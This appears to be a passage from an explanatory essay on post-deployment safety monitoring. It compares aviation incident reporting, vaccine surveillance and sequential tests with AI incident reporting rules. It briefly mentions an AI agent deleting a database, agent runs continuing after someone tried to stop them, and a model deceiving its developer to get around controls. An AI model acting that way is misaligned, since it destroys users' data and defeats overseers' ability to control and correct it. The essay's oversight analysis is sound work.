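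Each airline must also track its own shutdown rate over the past 12 months. If the rate exceeds a set limit, the airline has to look for common causes and report to the FAA. Tracking each airline separately can reveal a maintenance problem at one airline that would not show up in the worldwide average.

Poor maintenance can make engines fail together. In 1983 mechanics left oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. The crew shut down one engine as a precaution, and then the other two failed. They restarted the first engine in time to land. Rules for long flights far from airports now restrict airlines from having one mechanic do the same work on both engines of a twin-engine jet in one maintenance visit.

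### Reporting events that nearly caused an accident

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

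The accident led to a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can, within limits, report mistakes without giving their employer or the regulator a reason to punish them. Airlines also have to report certain events, including engine shutdowns and fires, even if no one was hurt. In the European Union, pilots and other staff normally have 72 hours to report events on a mandatory list, and the law protects them from punishment for most honest mistakes.

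These reports help because many accidents require several failures. A regulator that learns of the first can act before the others coincide with it. Reporting is less useful for an agent that can delete a database with one command, since there may be no earlier failure to report. It could still reveal cases where a permission check blocked such a command from another agent.

### What a medicine trial can miss

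Suppose a new medicine seriously harms one person in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in a trial. The chance that none of them suffers the harm is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{3{,}000} \approx 74\%.$$

If half of the 3,000 participants receive a placebo, the chance of seeing no cases rises to 86%. The trial would need about 30,000 people taking the medicine for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Even then, doctors might dismiss a single case as a coincidence.

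RotaShield was the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants given a placebo had intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. A difference that small could easily have been chance, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved the vaccine in August 1998.

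By early July 1999, a national system that collects reports of possible vaccine reactions had received 15 reports of intussusception, 12 of them within a week of a dose. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and chance alone would have produced roughly 15 cases within a week of a dose, so the reports did not prove that anything was wrong. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and early results from other studies also suggested a risk. Health officials advised doctors to suspend the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. A later study estimated one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants.

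The makers of two replacement vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's, and neither trial found one. Monitoring after approval then found a smaller risk of about one case per 20,000 to 100,000 infants. Doctors still use both vaccines because they prevent far more harm than they cause.

### Sequential tests on health records

In 1999 the first warning depended on doctors or parents suspecting a link and reporting it. Since the mid-2000s, a US network called the Vaccine Safety Datalink has also searched medical records for chosen conditions, often every week. If researchers simply applied an ordinary statistical test each week, they would eventually get a false alarm by chance. They can use a *sequential test* instead, which allows for repeated looks at the data. Let $c$ be the number of cases so far and $\mu$ the number expected without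 any risk from the vaccine. When $c$ is greater than $\mu$, one common test calculates

$$L = \mu - c + c \ln\frac{c}{\mu}$$

and raises an alarm if $L$ reaches a threshold. A threshold of about 3.3 limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% over a period in which chance alone would produce five cases.

Suppose one infant in 100,000 would normally have intussusception in the week after a dose, and the vaccine adds ten more cases per 100,000. The third case would arrive after about 27,000 doses on average. At that point $\mu$ is 0.27 and $L$ is about 4.5, so the test raises an alarm. RotaShield had reached about 1.5 million doses before officials suspended it. A real system would be slower because hospitals take time to enter diagnoses and researchers have to check them.

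Weekly monitoring helped show that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused more fever-related seizures than separate injections, about one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. In 2008 US advisers stopped recommending it over separate injections.

The test would suit a new version of an agent because it detects a risk that is present from the start. An owner could restart it after every update, using the old version's error rate to calculate $\mu$. If the old version made one error in 1,000 actions and the new one makes one in 100, the test would typically raise an alarm at the third error, after about 300 actions. The owner would still need Page's cumulative sum, which detects a change at an unknown time, to catch failures that begin later.

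Researchers must choose in advance which conditions to monitor, so people's reports remain important for detecting unexpected harms. In April 2021, US officials paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of unusual blood clots with low platelet levels among almost seven million recipients. This combination is so rare that even six cases were suspicious.

### Reporting duties for AI incidents

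Companies that operate self-driving cars already have a broad duty to report crashes. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation. Under most rules for other AI systems, companies only have to report much more serious harm.

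| Rule | Events that a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US order on automated driving | Crashes with injuries, opened airbags or specified damage | Five days for the more serious ones |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" with frontier models, such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
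| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and some other serious incidents | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |

Probably none of these rules would have covered the Replit agent's deletion of a database, the faults that made Claude's answers worse in August 2025, or most of the silent failures in Wu's assistant. SB 53 does cover one kind of event even when it harms no one. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

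The high thresholds spare companies from reporting every bad answer and regulators from sorting through trivial cases. But they also mean that regulators will learn of few sudden failures under the laws on general AI models before one does great damage. Aviation rules avoid both problems by listing particular events that must be reported, such as engine shutdowns. A comparable list for AI agents might include irreversible actions taken without permission, lost backups and runs that continued after someone tried to stop them.

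### What AI deployments have and lack

When self-driving cars, aircraft and medicines are in service, somebody measures how much people use them, companies or professionals report early signs of harm, and an authority can take a dangerous product out of use. AI deployments have only partial versions of these safeguards.

AI companies can count their agents' runs and actions more exactly than a health service can count how many people take a medicine. They rarely publish these counts alongside failures, so outsiders can seldom calculate a failure rate. An action is a less uniform unit than an engine hour, because reading a file and deleting one both count as one action. Separate counts for irreversible actions would be more informative. Companies would also have to restart each count after an important change to the model or harness, as regulators assess each combination of aircraft and engine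 separately.

Agents' logs contain many early signs of failure, but companies mostly choose which ones to make public. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published investigations have helped other developers, as United's warning would have helped TWA. No general rule requires companies to publish such investigations, and a company whose agent nearly destroyed a customer's data has an obvious reason not to disclose it.

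Developers can withdraw a faulty version from their own servers within hours, faster than a car maker can recall vehicles for a mechanical repair. EU regulators can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, while SB 53 relies on fines. If a company has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, no order can retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.
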